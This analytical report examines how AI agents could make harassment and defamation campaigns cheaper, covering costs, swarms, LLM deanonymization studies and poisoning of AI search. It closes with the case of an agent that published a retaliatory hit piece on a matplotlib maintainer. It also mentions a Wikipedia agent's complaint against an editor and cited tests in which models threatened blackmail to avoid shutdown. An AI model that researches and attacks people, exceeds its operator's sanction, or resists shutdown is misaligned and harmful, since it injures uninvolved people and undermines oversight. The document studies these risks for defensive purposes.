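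Accounts that already have a history and followers cost much more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale in 11 online marketplaces. The median asking price was $14 for Facebook, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok, though sellers may have accepted less. An old account is worth paying for partly because, as *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) notes, it gets around checks that treat new accounts as suspicious.

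With established X accounts, the agent in the worked example saves only 17% of the total cost, because both attackers pay $5,100 for accounts. The number of accounts matters as much as their price. In ICFJ's data on Maria Ressa, the accounts behind the most explicit tweets sent an average of about 1.4 of them each. To imitate that pattern with 6,000 messages, an attacker would need about 4,300 accounts, which would cost roughly $430 if new or $73,000 if established, with or without an agent.

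Account removals add to the cost of a campaign. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that five weeks after their purchases, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts involved. The rate was 82% on X and 4% on TikTok. These accounts belonged to commercial providers and sent engagement in bulk, so an account that sends one abusive message a day might last longer.

Automation saves some of the work of opening and running accounts. The same researchers built a program that created accounts on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, although Facebook and Bluesky suspended its accounts immediately. They also connected a language model and an image generator to a publishing service, which posted on every platform in the experiment without further human work.

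An agent may be able to pay a person to do a job it can't do itself. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents hire people for small tasks. One client offered 500 people $1 each to follow a social media account, and another wanted workers to create Gmail accounts. Hiring through an agent saves the attacker time, but the attacker still has to pay the workers.

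### The expected penalty

A model provider can close an attacker's account. Musser assumes that regaining access would take half an hour to two hours of work, which costs $6.84 on average. If the provider catches one message in 1,000, the campaign in the example loses access about six times and pays $41. At one in 100 the cost is about $410, and at one in ten it is about $4,100, more than writing the messages by hand would cost. An attacker who can switch to a slightly worse open-weight model has little reason to pay the higher amounts.

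Legal penalties can be far larger. The US Federal Communications Commission imposed a $6 million fine on the man behind a robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. That case involved election calls to voters, so it doesn't show what a harasser would pay. But even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fine that size adds $6,000 to the expected cost, more than everything else in the basic example combined. For an anonymous attacker in a country that won't investigate, the expected penalty may be close to zero. It is probably small for many domestic attackers too, since only about one in forty women in the UN Women survey said the authorities had brought charges.

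Agents could make an attacker more or less likely to be caught. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that a model removes the need to hire people who might jeopardise an operation. However, using a commercial model leaves records with its provider. Anthropic, for example, keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A former partner who sends abuse through an agent is also still the first person the target will suspect.

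### Swarms

The worked example has one agent that does what a paid writer would do. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of agents to do things that human teams could not match in speed or cost. Maria Ressa is one of the authors. They define a malicious swarm by five abilities:

- Its agents have lasting identities and memories.
- They coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
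- They adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's replies.
- They need very little human oversight.
- They can operate on several platforms.

Most of these abilities reduce labour in the cost formula. An agent that remembers the target doesn't need to repeat its research, and one that adapts to replies makes decisions a supervisor would otherwise make. An agent that varies its content saves people the work of rewriting one accusation in 50 voices, and the variation may also make the accounts harder for a platform to link.

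Schroeder and colleagues argue that agents' around-the-clock presence turns influence into long-term infrastructure. Someone who hires people to harass a target has to pay them for every additional month, while an agent's operator pays mostly for tokens and replacement accounts. Someone with a grudge who uses an agent would also have less reason to stop out of boredom or exhaustion.

Other claimed abilities seem less useful against one person. The paper predicts that swarms will run millions of small tests and spread the messages that work best. This makes sense for an audience of millions, but a single target provides few reactions to measure, and perhaps none after she stops answering. Even so, one upset reply could reveal which subject hurts her.

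Schroeder and colleagues write that swarms can "cheaply unleash coordinated synthetic harassment" against politicians, academics, whistleblowers, journalists and others. They warn that targets may withdraw from public life before monitoring teams can tell the attack from genuine criticism. This is plausible, but the passage gives no documented case or cost estimate, and they describe their pathways to harm as conditional.

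*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) defines swarms more carefully, distinguishing four levels of automation. At the first, people use a model to write or translate messages. At the second, they direct a set of fake personas with different identities. Only at the third do several agents react to events and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, which the paper treats as speculative, the agents also revise their own intermediate goals.

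This definition of a swarm excludes large volumes of AI-written text, botnets that repost the same material on a schedule, and people who use AI to manage several accounts. It would also exclude the automatic publishing system built by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, which posted prepared types of content without adapting to anyone. The agent in the worked example reads the target's posts and responds to them, but it isn't a swarm because it is one agent with many accounts.

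Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying judgement, local knowledge and credible accounts. They also note that experiments with small models show how cheaply someone can produce political messages, but these experiments do not establish the cost of a complete campaign. The $360 in the worked example also covers only the messages.

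### Whether reach is the bottleneck

Many researchers doubt that cheaper writing changes much. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that distribution is the hard part of an influence operation and that generative AI does not make it cheaper. They examined 78 uses of AI in elections in 2024 and judged 39 deceptive. They estimate that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case.

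In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) add that people who do see political messages rarely change their minds. They cite a combined analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. Extra text from a model should not achieve much more than professional campaigns with large budgets do.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 influence operation, with no detected effect on opinions or turnout. They treat the case as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But the limit could equally have been reach, since more posts would not have helped if the same few people had seen them.

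Attackers can buy some reach. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on advertisements run from fake accounts and received 206,234 views but only 200 likes, about one per thousand views.

The objection is largely right about reputational attacks, which depend on readers, with two qualifications. An employer who looks up a job applicant may have no existing opinion of them, unlike voters considering a presidential candidate, so the evidence on political persuasion may not apply. The attacker may also need to reach only that employer.

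Harassers can pressure a target without an audience. They only need a way to reach that person, whose address or account is often public. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection therefore applies less to Schroeder, Cha and colleagues' prediction about harassment than to their predictions about public opinion. Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their argument to political misinformation and list intimate images made without consent among the real dangers of AI.

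Even direct pressure takes effort to deliver. The target can close her inbox to strangers, and filters may catch messages before she sees them, so the attacker needs accounts whose messages get through.

Attackers can also use a well-known target's existing audience. The analytics company Cyabra, which contributed to *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, found that newer fake accounts post fewer messages on their own pages and more comments beneath posts by influencers, journalists and public figures. A false accusation under a journalist's article reaches her readers without the attacker having to build a following, but this tactic works poorly against someone with few followers.

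### New attackers and less prominent targets

If tailored harassment takes fewer hours, people who had a motive but not the time may begin to do it. In the worked example, a campaign run by hand takes 310 hours in a month, close to two full-time jobs. Only an organisation, a group or someone unusually obsessed would manage that. With an agent, it takes 25 hours, which someone with a job could fit into evenings and weekends.

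Lower costs could also change who is targeted. A government may think it worth paying several people to harass a famous journalist, but not a local councillor or a witness in a minor court case. If each target cost less, the government could harass them too. Private attackers usually choose someone they know, so new private attackers would mainly target people unknown to the public.

This is a prediction, and the actual effect may be smaller. Lack of time may not be the main thing stopping most people. Many would not harass anyone however little time or money it took, or fear that the target would recognise them. An agent can also find less material to use against a target who has posted little online. Musser warns that propagandists do not always adopt cheaper methods, citing the wave of Russian deepfakes that analysts expected in the 2010s but that was slow to arrive. Bulk comments were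 already cheap enough for almost anyone to use against a neighbour, and no available survey shows how many people did.

Researchers could test this prediction by recording who the attacker and target were in each confirmed case and how many hours the attacker spent. If the prediction is correct, the share of cases with a lone attacker and a little-known target should rise as agents spread. News reports alone could not test this reliably, because journalists are more likely to hear about attacks on well-known people.

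## Experiments on researching a person and planting claims

Researchers have run separate experiments on several steps of a campaign, testing whether an agent can identify the person behind a pseudonym, whether AI search tools repeat a false claim from a planted web page, and whether people can recognise generated text.

### Identifying the person behind an account

In the fullest of these experiments, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) gave an agent with web search a description of a pseudonymous user and asked it to identify the person.

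The researchers needed to know the users' real identities to score the answers, so they started with people who hadn't tried to hide. These were 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, removing names, handles, links and other details that led straight to the person but keeping broader information such as institutions, age and interests. The agent then had to work out who each user was.

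It named 226 of the 338 people correctly (67% recall), named the wrong person 25 times and made no guess for 86. The published counts don't explain the one remaining profile. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

The recall figure would probably be lower for more careful people. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page has little reason to be vague about their employer or city elsewhere, and those clues remain after a model deletes the link. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. In a smaller test on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, the agent identified only nine, probably because many of their posts were about generic software topics.

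A test on real redacted documents better shows how well an agent can identify people when someone has tried to protect their identities. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with some identifying details removed. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged that it got nine right, which is 27% of those 33 but only 7% of everyone interviewed, and that it named two people whose careers didn't fit the transcripts. It refused or made no guess in the other 22 cases. The researchers had no list of the right answers to check the matches against.

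Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had already identified six scientists from the same interviews. Li points out that the scientists' remarks could lead others to think they relied too much on AI and to doubt their research. Deanonymisation can therefore damage a person's reputation even if no one makes a false claim.

Lermen and colleagues also built a system without web search to measure the method at a larger scale. A model summarises what each account reveals, the system searches for similar profiles, and a model compares the most likely candidates and rates its confidence. The system makes a guess only if the confidence is high enough. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found the right account for 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. This test resembles the task of a stalker who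 knows the target's name and wants to find their pseudonymous accounts.

People who write more are much easier to match across accounts. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts about films into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users whose two accounts had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is in cost, not ability. A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues but might need hours to follow them. They did not time any investigators on these profiles, so the saving is an estimate. Even so, $4 is little compared with the $537 it costs to run the previous section's basic month-long campaign with an agent. Pseudonyms have protected many people because nobody thought identifying them was worth an investigator's time. That protection weakens when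 a search costs a few dollars.

### How many people an agent would wrongly name

Given 1,000 profiles like those from Hacker News, the agent would name about 669 people correctly and 74 wrongly, at a total cost of $1,000 to $4,000. For a single target, the chance of it naming the wrong person is about 7%.

Those figures assume that every profile has a match to find. In reality, the person behind an account may have no public page, or may have revealed too little. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision in such cases:

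*Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)*

Here π is the share of profiles that have a match, and TPR is recall. FMR is the share of profiles with a match for which the system names the wrong person. FPIR is the share of profiles without a match for which it names anyone. In the Hacker News test, π was 1, TPR was 0.669 and FMR was 0.074. The researchers did not measure FPIR for the web-search agent, so the table below uses an assumed value of 0.074, the same as FMR.

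| Profiles with a match, out of 1,000 | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 669 | 74 | 90% |
| 500 | 334 | 74 | 82% |
| 100 | 67 | 74 | 47% |

In the last row, more than half of the people named are bystanders. The share of bystanders also rises when people are harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues expect recall to fall for ordinary pseudonymous users but see no reason for wrong guesses to become more frequent. But if wrong guesses stay equally frequent while correct ones become rarer, wrong guesses make up a larger share of the total.

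An attacker can reduce these errors by acting only on the most confident matches, as the larger system allows. But harassers have less reason than investigators to be careful, because someone else suffers if the match is wrong. An agent that publishes its findings without a person's approval might not check the match at all.

A false match is also likely to look convincing, because the agent chooses someone who resembles the target and may live in the same city or work in the same field. Strangers might then send threats to this bystander's home over posts the bystander never wrote, and it is hard to prove that an anonymous account belongs to someone else.

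*SearchAuditor* (2026), an audit of search agents, describes an error of this kind. A model had to identify someone from three clues, one of which was that people had mocked the person's looks on social media. It relied on a search result without checking it properly, concluded that the results "clearly point to" one man, and named him, but the correct answer was someone else. The mistake led only to a wrong answer on a benchmark, but an agent writing an article could have published it.

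### Whether AI search repeats a planted claim

AI search tools could help spread a false article about someone, because they look up web pages and combine them into one answer. They may be most vulnerable in a "data void", a subject on which the web has little or no reliable information.

For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 topics and published one page about each. One page gave a false explanation of why small aircraft at an air show were all painted red. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted pages appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always with a link.

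Whether a page appeared in answers depended most on the site that hosted it. Pages on an established website appeared in 56% of answers, while pages on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine never appeared. Posting a generated article at a free web address is therefore not enough for an attacker.

Of the answers that used or cited a planted page, 73% contained no warning about it. Asking sceptically did not reliably keep the page out of the answer, but it raised the share of planted material that came with a warning from 16% for neutral questions to 41%. An employer casually looking up a job applicant would be more likely to ask a neutral question.

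Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search services. They published three posts on each of ten invented topics and asked the services about the topics every day for a week. Nine of the topics appeared in at least one service's answers, and 29% of the 2,100 answers repeated planted details. However, none of the services cited any of the 40 posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves.

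The effect was much weaker when the web already covered the subject. In a separate test, once a service had begun to cite the researchers' posts, 32% of its answers about an invented concept repeated planted details, compared with 3.5% of its answers about a matter of opinion that was already widely discussed. This suggests that well-known people have some protection that private individuals lack.

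Liu and colleagues took down their articles after 11 days, but some services still cited them during the remaining four days of the test. A target who persuades a website to remove a false article may therefore find that chatbots continue to repeat it for a while.

People can also buy this kind of publicity. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service published 13 posts within half an hour, and one AI search tool repeated details from them within the next hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

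A tool can mention a claim without accepting it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 models recommended a product or service after reading planted search results. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates apply only once the search engine has found the planted pages, and Guerra and colleagues' results show that getting them found is a substantial obstacle.

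The models were more likely to accept a claim when several different sources supported it, but not when one source repeated it. This matters because agents can easily rewrite one accusation as a news article, a forum post and a complaint from a supposed colleague. They would still need accounts or websites to publish these in different places.

Greater suspicion can also lead a model to reject true information. In an additional test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rejected OpenClaw, a real program, in eight of ten cases that contained no planted material. A model that rejects everything unfamiliar could dismiss a true accusation against someone powerful.

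### Claims about people

Most of these experiments avoided accusations against people. But Reboot Online, a marketing agency, invented a man with no online presence and published damaging claims about him. It then asked several AI models the same questions about him, and the claims appeared in their answers. A man about whom nothing else has been published is the easiest possible target, and marketing agencies can benefit when companies worry about what AI says about them.

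The BBC reporter Thomas Germain planted harmless claims about real people. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs. He put himself first and included colleagues who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking.

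Germain and his colleagues already had public careers, but presumably nobody had written about their hot dog eating. So even a well-known person can have a data void around a particular subject, which an attacker could exploit by inventing an accusation unlike anything previously written about the target. But the hot dog claim was a harmless joke, and a model might scrutinize a claim that someone committed a crime more closely.

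A target's denial may not stop AI models from repeating a false claim. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, by the marketing software company Ahrefs, describes inventing a paperweight manufacturer and planting conflicting stories about it. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all presented a fake investigation's claims as true despite the manufacturer's official denial, and repeated a false name for its founder. PPC Land reports that the journalist Roger Montti disputed Ahrefs' conclusions. An invented company has no customers, public records or past press coverage, so the models had little evidence favoring its website over an apparently independent article. A private person with no public record would be in a similar position.

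Chatbots have done better with false claims that journalists and researchers already follow. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR quotes a ChatGPT answer warning that some figures about a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media.

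That result is encouraging for politicians and other public figures, but usually nobody publishes a fact-check of a rumour about a nurse or a school board candidate. Fact-checks also do not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

Models can also invent accusations without any planted page. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model's developers tested for this, partly by trying to get the model to make up a lawsuit against a private person. It refused in the vast majority of cases, but results varied considerably between languages and names. The developers did not test whether the model would repeat an accusation it had found online.

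Some of these weaknesses may already be less serious. In May 2026, the BBC's *The AI at Google is being manipulated* reported that Google and other AI companies were trying to fix the problem. Liu and colleagues ran their main tests in March and April, so their figures do not measure how well later defences work.

### How readers respond

Evidence on whether readers can recognise generated attacks is indirect. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 generated ones and found that neither people nor machines could tell them apart. But these were product reviews, and most were favourable, with an average rating of 4.4 for the real ones and 3.9 for the generated ones. A reader who knows the person under attack might notice mistakes that a shopper would miss.

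An experiment by Heiding and others, cited by Lermen and colleagues, provides more relevant evidence because it tested messages written for particular people. Agents collected public information about people and used it to write them phishing emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link. People clicked as often as they did on emails written by human experts. The experiment measured actual clicks rather than what people said they would do. It shows that generated messages can seem credible, but not that they would be as frightening or hurtful as human ones.

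Arguments generated by AI can also change what people believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, participants' belief in it rose substantially.

Two of their other findings are more reassuring. Later corrections reversed the effect, and the model's arguments for a conspiracy had little influence on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. If accusations against a person work the same way, some readers might believe them without passing them on. But corrections help only the people who see them, and skimming an article is very different from having a conversation with a model that answers your doubts.

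No published experiment appears to have compared personal attacks written by humans with ones written by machines about the same target. The school board study by Thatcher, Stäcker and Hett showed that a simulated attack could make people less willing to enter public life, but it did not test whether they reacted differently if they thought a machine had written the attack. They might find such an attack less hurtful because no person hated them enough to write it, or more frightening because a program could keep attacking them indefinitely.

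To separate these effects, researchers could show people the same hostile message and vary only what they tell participants about its author. They could also compare human-written and AI-generated messages without revealing who wrote them. Together, the results would show whether belief about the author matters more than the text.

### Why nobody has tested a whole campaign

No published experiment has had an agent research a real person, write accusations, publish them, respond to the target and continue for weeks. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps would not reliably estimate the success rate of such a campaign. The 67% for identifying Hacker News users and the 31% for planted pages multiply to 21%, but they come from different tasks under different conditions. The rates may also be related, because the people who are easiest to identify have usually published a lot about themselves,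 which may make a false claim about them harder to plant.

A realistic experiment would have to frighten someone or damage their reputation. If researchers explained the attack in advance to get consent, the participant would know the threats were not real, which would change the reaction being measured. Without consent, the experiment would be harassment. Either way, it could affect relatives, employers and people with the same name who had not agreed to take part, and the researchers could not tell every stranger who had read the claims that they were false.

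The existing studies stopped well short of a real attack on a person. Lermen and colleagues, who had approval from ETH Zurich's ethics board, did not try to identify any truly pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit and did not release their code. Guerra and colleagues invented the people and organisations on their pages, avoided defamatory claims and took the sites down afterwards.

Researchers could safely test more of a campaign by directing agents at an invented person on a closed copy of a social network. *IO Factory* already simulates influence campaigns. A test on an invented person could measure how many hours of supervision an agent needs and how often it makes mistakes or stops before finishing, but not how afraid a real target would be or whether a real employer would believe the accusations.

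## A documented case: the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent attacked a real person on the open internet, something researchers have avoided letting agents do. The target was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month. The incident is unusually well documented because the agent posted and submitted code in public, Shambaugh wrote four articles about it, and the operator eventually gave an anonymous account of what happened. But nobody has published the agent's logs.

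### From a closed request to an attack

Matplotlib's maintainers had been receiving a surge of low-quality code from people using coding agents, so they required that any new submission involve a person who understands the change. Shambaugh had found a small possible speed-up and written it up as a "good first issue", a task meant to teach newcomers how to contribute. He explained on The Shamblog that this took longer than making the change himself would have.

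The agent MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, submitted code for this task as a pull request (a proposed change). *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) dates the request to 9 February, but Shambaugh's activity data place it in a run that began on the evening of Tuesday, 10 February. Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February, explaining that the task was for human contributors.

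The agent looked up Shambaugh's record on GitHub and published an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then linked to the article from the closed request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the accompanying comment, which ended with "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

In the article, the agent called Shambaugh a hypocrite because matplotlib had accepted a change of his that made some code 25% faster but rejected the agent's change, which the agent measured as a 36% speedup. It claimed that he felt threatened by AI and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, ignored context and presented invented details as fact.

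Some of the article was true. Shambaugh had closed the request because an agent sent it, and he had contributed speed improvements of his own. The agent added a motive it had no evidence for and left out why the task was reserved for newcomers. Readers who checked the accurate facts may have found the rest more believable. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

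The agent described its own actions in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the heading "Counterattack", it listed the article, the comment and the creation of a "permanent public record". One of its lessons was "Research is weaponizable". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to other maintainers and document future incidents. It also recorded that it had given the wrong address for its article and had to delete the comment and post it again.

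Those plans could have turned one article into a campaign, but Shambaugh reported no further attacks. The agent published an apology within days, left the original article online and kept submitting code to other projects.

### The operator's account

The operator came forward six days after the attack. The Shamblog reports that the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

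The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects. The operator told it to schedule its own checks for mentions, new projects and replies. They also told it to blog frequently, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, they typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

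The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent posted it. The operator probably left out the word "not" in one line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", because the line comes between two denials. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator's only reply was "you should act more professional".

The operator later apologised conditionally, as quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." They did not explain why they let the agent run for six more days.

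If this account is true, the attack took none of the operator's time, while the earlier cost estimate for a month-long campaign included half an hour of supervision a day. But the operator had told the agent to publish often and to reply without asking, so nobody could stop the article before it appeared.

### The personality file

The operator also published SOUL.md, the agent's personality file. It began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and later included instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out", champion free speech and not "stand down" when the agent was right. The file also had a rule against being an "asshole" or leaking private information, but no separate check enforced it.

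Shambaugh found no sign of a known jailbreak, meaning text designed to get a model past its safety training. The file had no layers of role-play, hidden code or strange strings of characters. The Shamblog quotes another writer, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration". Many people who would never try to defeat a model's safeguards could write something similar to get a more entertaining assistant.

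It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator said they did not know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line had appeared or changed. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, such as "Your a" and "1st ammendment", while others resemble a model's writing.

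A copy of the file later appeared on the agent's blog. It matched the operator's version except for several missing lines at the end. This is weak confirmation because the operator could also post to that blog.

### Three explanations

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. He did not calculate these figures from data.

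Some of the best evidence comes from the account's GitHub activity, which a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours into that period. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand. But the data do not include the operator's private messages, and the operator could have ordered the article in a few seconds.

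The writing also suggests that a machine wrote the posts. The account published two posts of about a thousand words in quick succession, with the bold text, dashes and short lead-in questions typical of a language model. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and rambled more. It also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones, so the operator probably wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in.

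Together, the activity and the writing are strong evidence against a human impostor. Shambaugh's main arguments for that explanation were that nothing like this had happened before and that people often pose as agents. He cited an early Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as agents.

Neither kind of evidence does much to show whether the agent attacked unprompted or on its operator's orders. A model would have written the article just as quickly, and in much the same style, if the operator had asked for it. Shambaugh had to rely on weaker signs to choose between the two explanations.

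Several details suggest that nobody told the agent to attack. Nobody had much reason to expect the article to attract attention. The agent apologised and attacked no one else, which does not fit an operator who wanted to provoke people. The article also stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was looking after the blog. In a later comment on GitHub, the agent wrote that its operator had not given it guidance about arguing with maintainers until after the incident. But in the same comment it seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on the comment.

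Other evidence suggests the operator may have ordered the attack. The operator could send the agent messages at any time, and no one can verify their identity or the file they published. They may have wanted attention, and they waited six days to come forward. A cryptocurrency named RATHBUN appeared an hour or two after the story became popular on Hacker News. This could suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh thought opportunists had probably created it.

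The gap between 75% and 20% therefore depends largely on the operator's account, and the operator has good reason to play down their part. Someone who disregards that account could reasonably assign the two explanations much closer probabilities.

Shambaugh also saw two ways the agent could have come to attack him unprompted. The operator may have written a combative SOUL.md file and paid little attention to the result, or the agent may have gradually made the file combative through its own edits. He suspected a mixture of the two. Which one happened could affect how far the operator is liable, and earlier versions of the file might settle the question.

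### The sceptics

Many people doubted the story from the start. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026) argued that apparent autonomy in AI experiments tends to disappear once the instructions become public. It asked which model was involved, who set up the blog, and whether people had told the software to react angrily. But it wrongly assumed that a laboratory had staged the incident, and asked about Shambaugh's connection to Anthropic.

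If the operator's statement is true, the agent was working on real projects and had set up the blog on the operator's instructions. The model that wrote the attack and the full text it received are still unknown. The sceptical argument was partly right, because the instructions did include a combative personality. But telling an agent to stand its ground is different from telling it to attack a particular man. An attack can be unprompted in the sense that nobody asked for it, even if a person wrote the instructions that made it likely.

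Others took no side. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, published before the operator came forward, concluded that there was no way to know whether the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this but noted that its owner could easily have prompted it to. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, wrote that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

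Later publications have treated the incident as established without adding much evidence. *No One to Blame* (2026), a paper on accountability, relied on Shambaugh's report for the events. Manita and Amari used the case as a central example of an agent contributing to software without meaningful human approval. Anthropic called it a "real-world warning sign". The case is now well known, but these publications don't show that anyone has checked the operator's story.

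Logs of the agent's sessions on 10 and 11 February, including the operator's messages, would be much better evidence. The model providers may have kept some of the requests, but each would have only part of the record because the operator divided the work between companies.

### How much harm the attack did

Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had already identified the author as an agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might hurt him. He had tried similar tools himself, removed his personal information from data brokers and frozen his credit reports. He also had time to draft a reply for hours that same day. On The Shamblog, he wrote that the reply had worked "for now" but that the next thousand people would not be ready.

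The attack failed in its apparent aim of getting the code into matplotlib. Shambaugh still wrote on The Shamblog that it was effective, because about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. He did not sample comments systematically, and some commenters may have disliked matplotlib's rule without believing that he was insecure or prejudiced. Still, the pattern suggests that his reply helped mainly where people saw it.

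That reply also brought the attack to a larger audience. Willison and 404 Media learned of the story from Shambaugh's blog. The agent's article was on a free website, and the experiments by Guerra and colleagues suggest that chatbots may not find such a page on their own. Without press coverage, far fewer people might have read the article. But the coverage usually included Shambaugh's side. An employer who looked up a less prominent target might never find that person's side.

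On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. It withdrew the story the same day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations. 404 Media reports that Benj Edwards, one of the story's two writers, took responsibility. Edwards said he had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for a direct quotation. Ars Technica later dismissed him, according to the OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026).

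The false quotations harmed Shambaugh in a different way from the agent's attack. Those he and 404 Media reproduced are general warnings about AI agents, similar to his real views, and do not accuse him of anything. Journalists, not MJ Rathbun, were responsible for publishing them. He could complain to a named editor and get a retraction and an apology, whereas for six days he had nobody to contact about the agent. But he had to correct the coverage of the attack as well as the attack itself.

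The maintainer's greatest fear was blackmail. On The Shamblog, he compared the incident to tests in which Anthropic's models threatened to expose an affair to avoid a shutdown, and asked what an agent could make people do if it found real secrets. MJ Rathbun made no such threat and published its accusations immediately. But the incident shows that an agent can gather material about someone and use it against them, which blackmail would also require.

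### Other reported cases

Few other public reports describe an agent attacking an individual. The closest parallel comes from Wikipedia. In March 2026, volunteer editors noticed that an account called TomWikiAssist was creating articles that seemed to be written by a language model. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

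About a week later, an editor asked the agent about its purpose, and the agent named its supposed operator in its answer. Someone tried the string again, but it had no effect. The agent then wrote a complaint about that editor on its own discussion page. It alleged harassment and the use of a slur, "clanker", and asked other editors to file the complaint because the block prevented it from doing so.

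The agent also complained on its blog of being "interrogated about whether I was real enough", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent accepted the block itself as "Fair".

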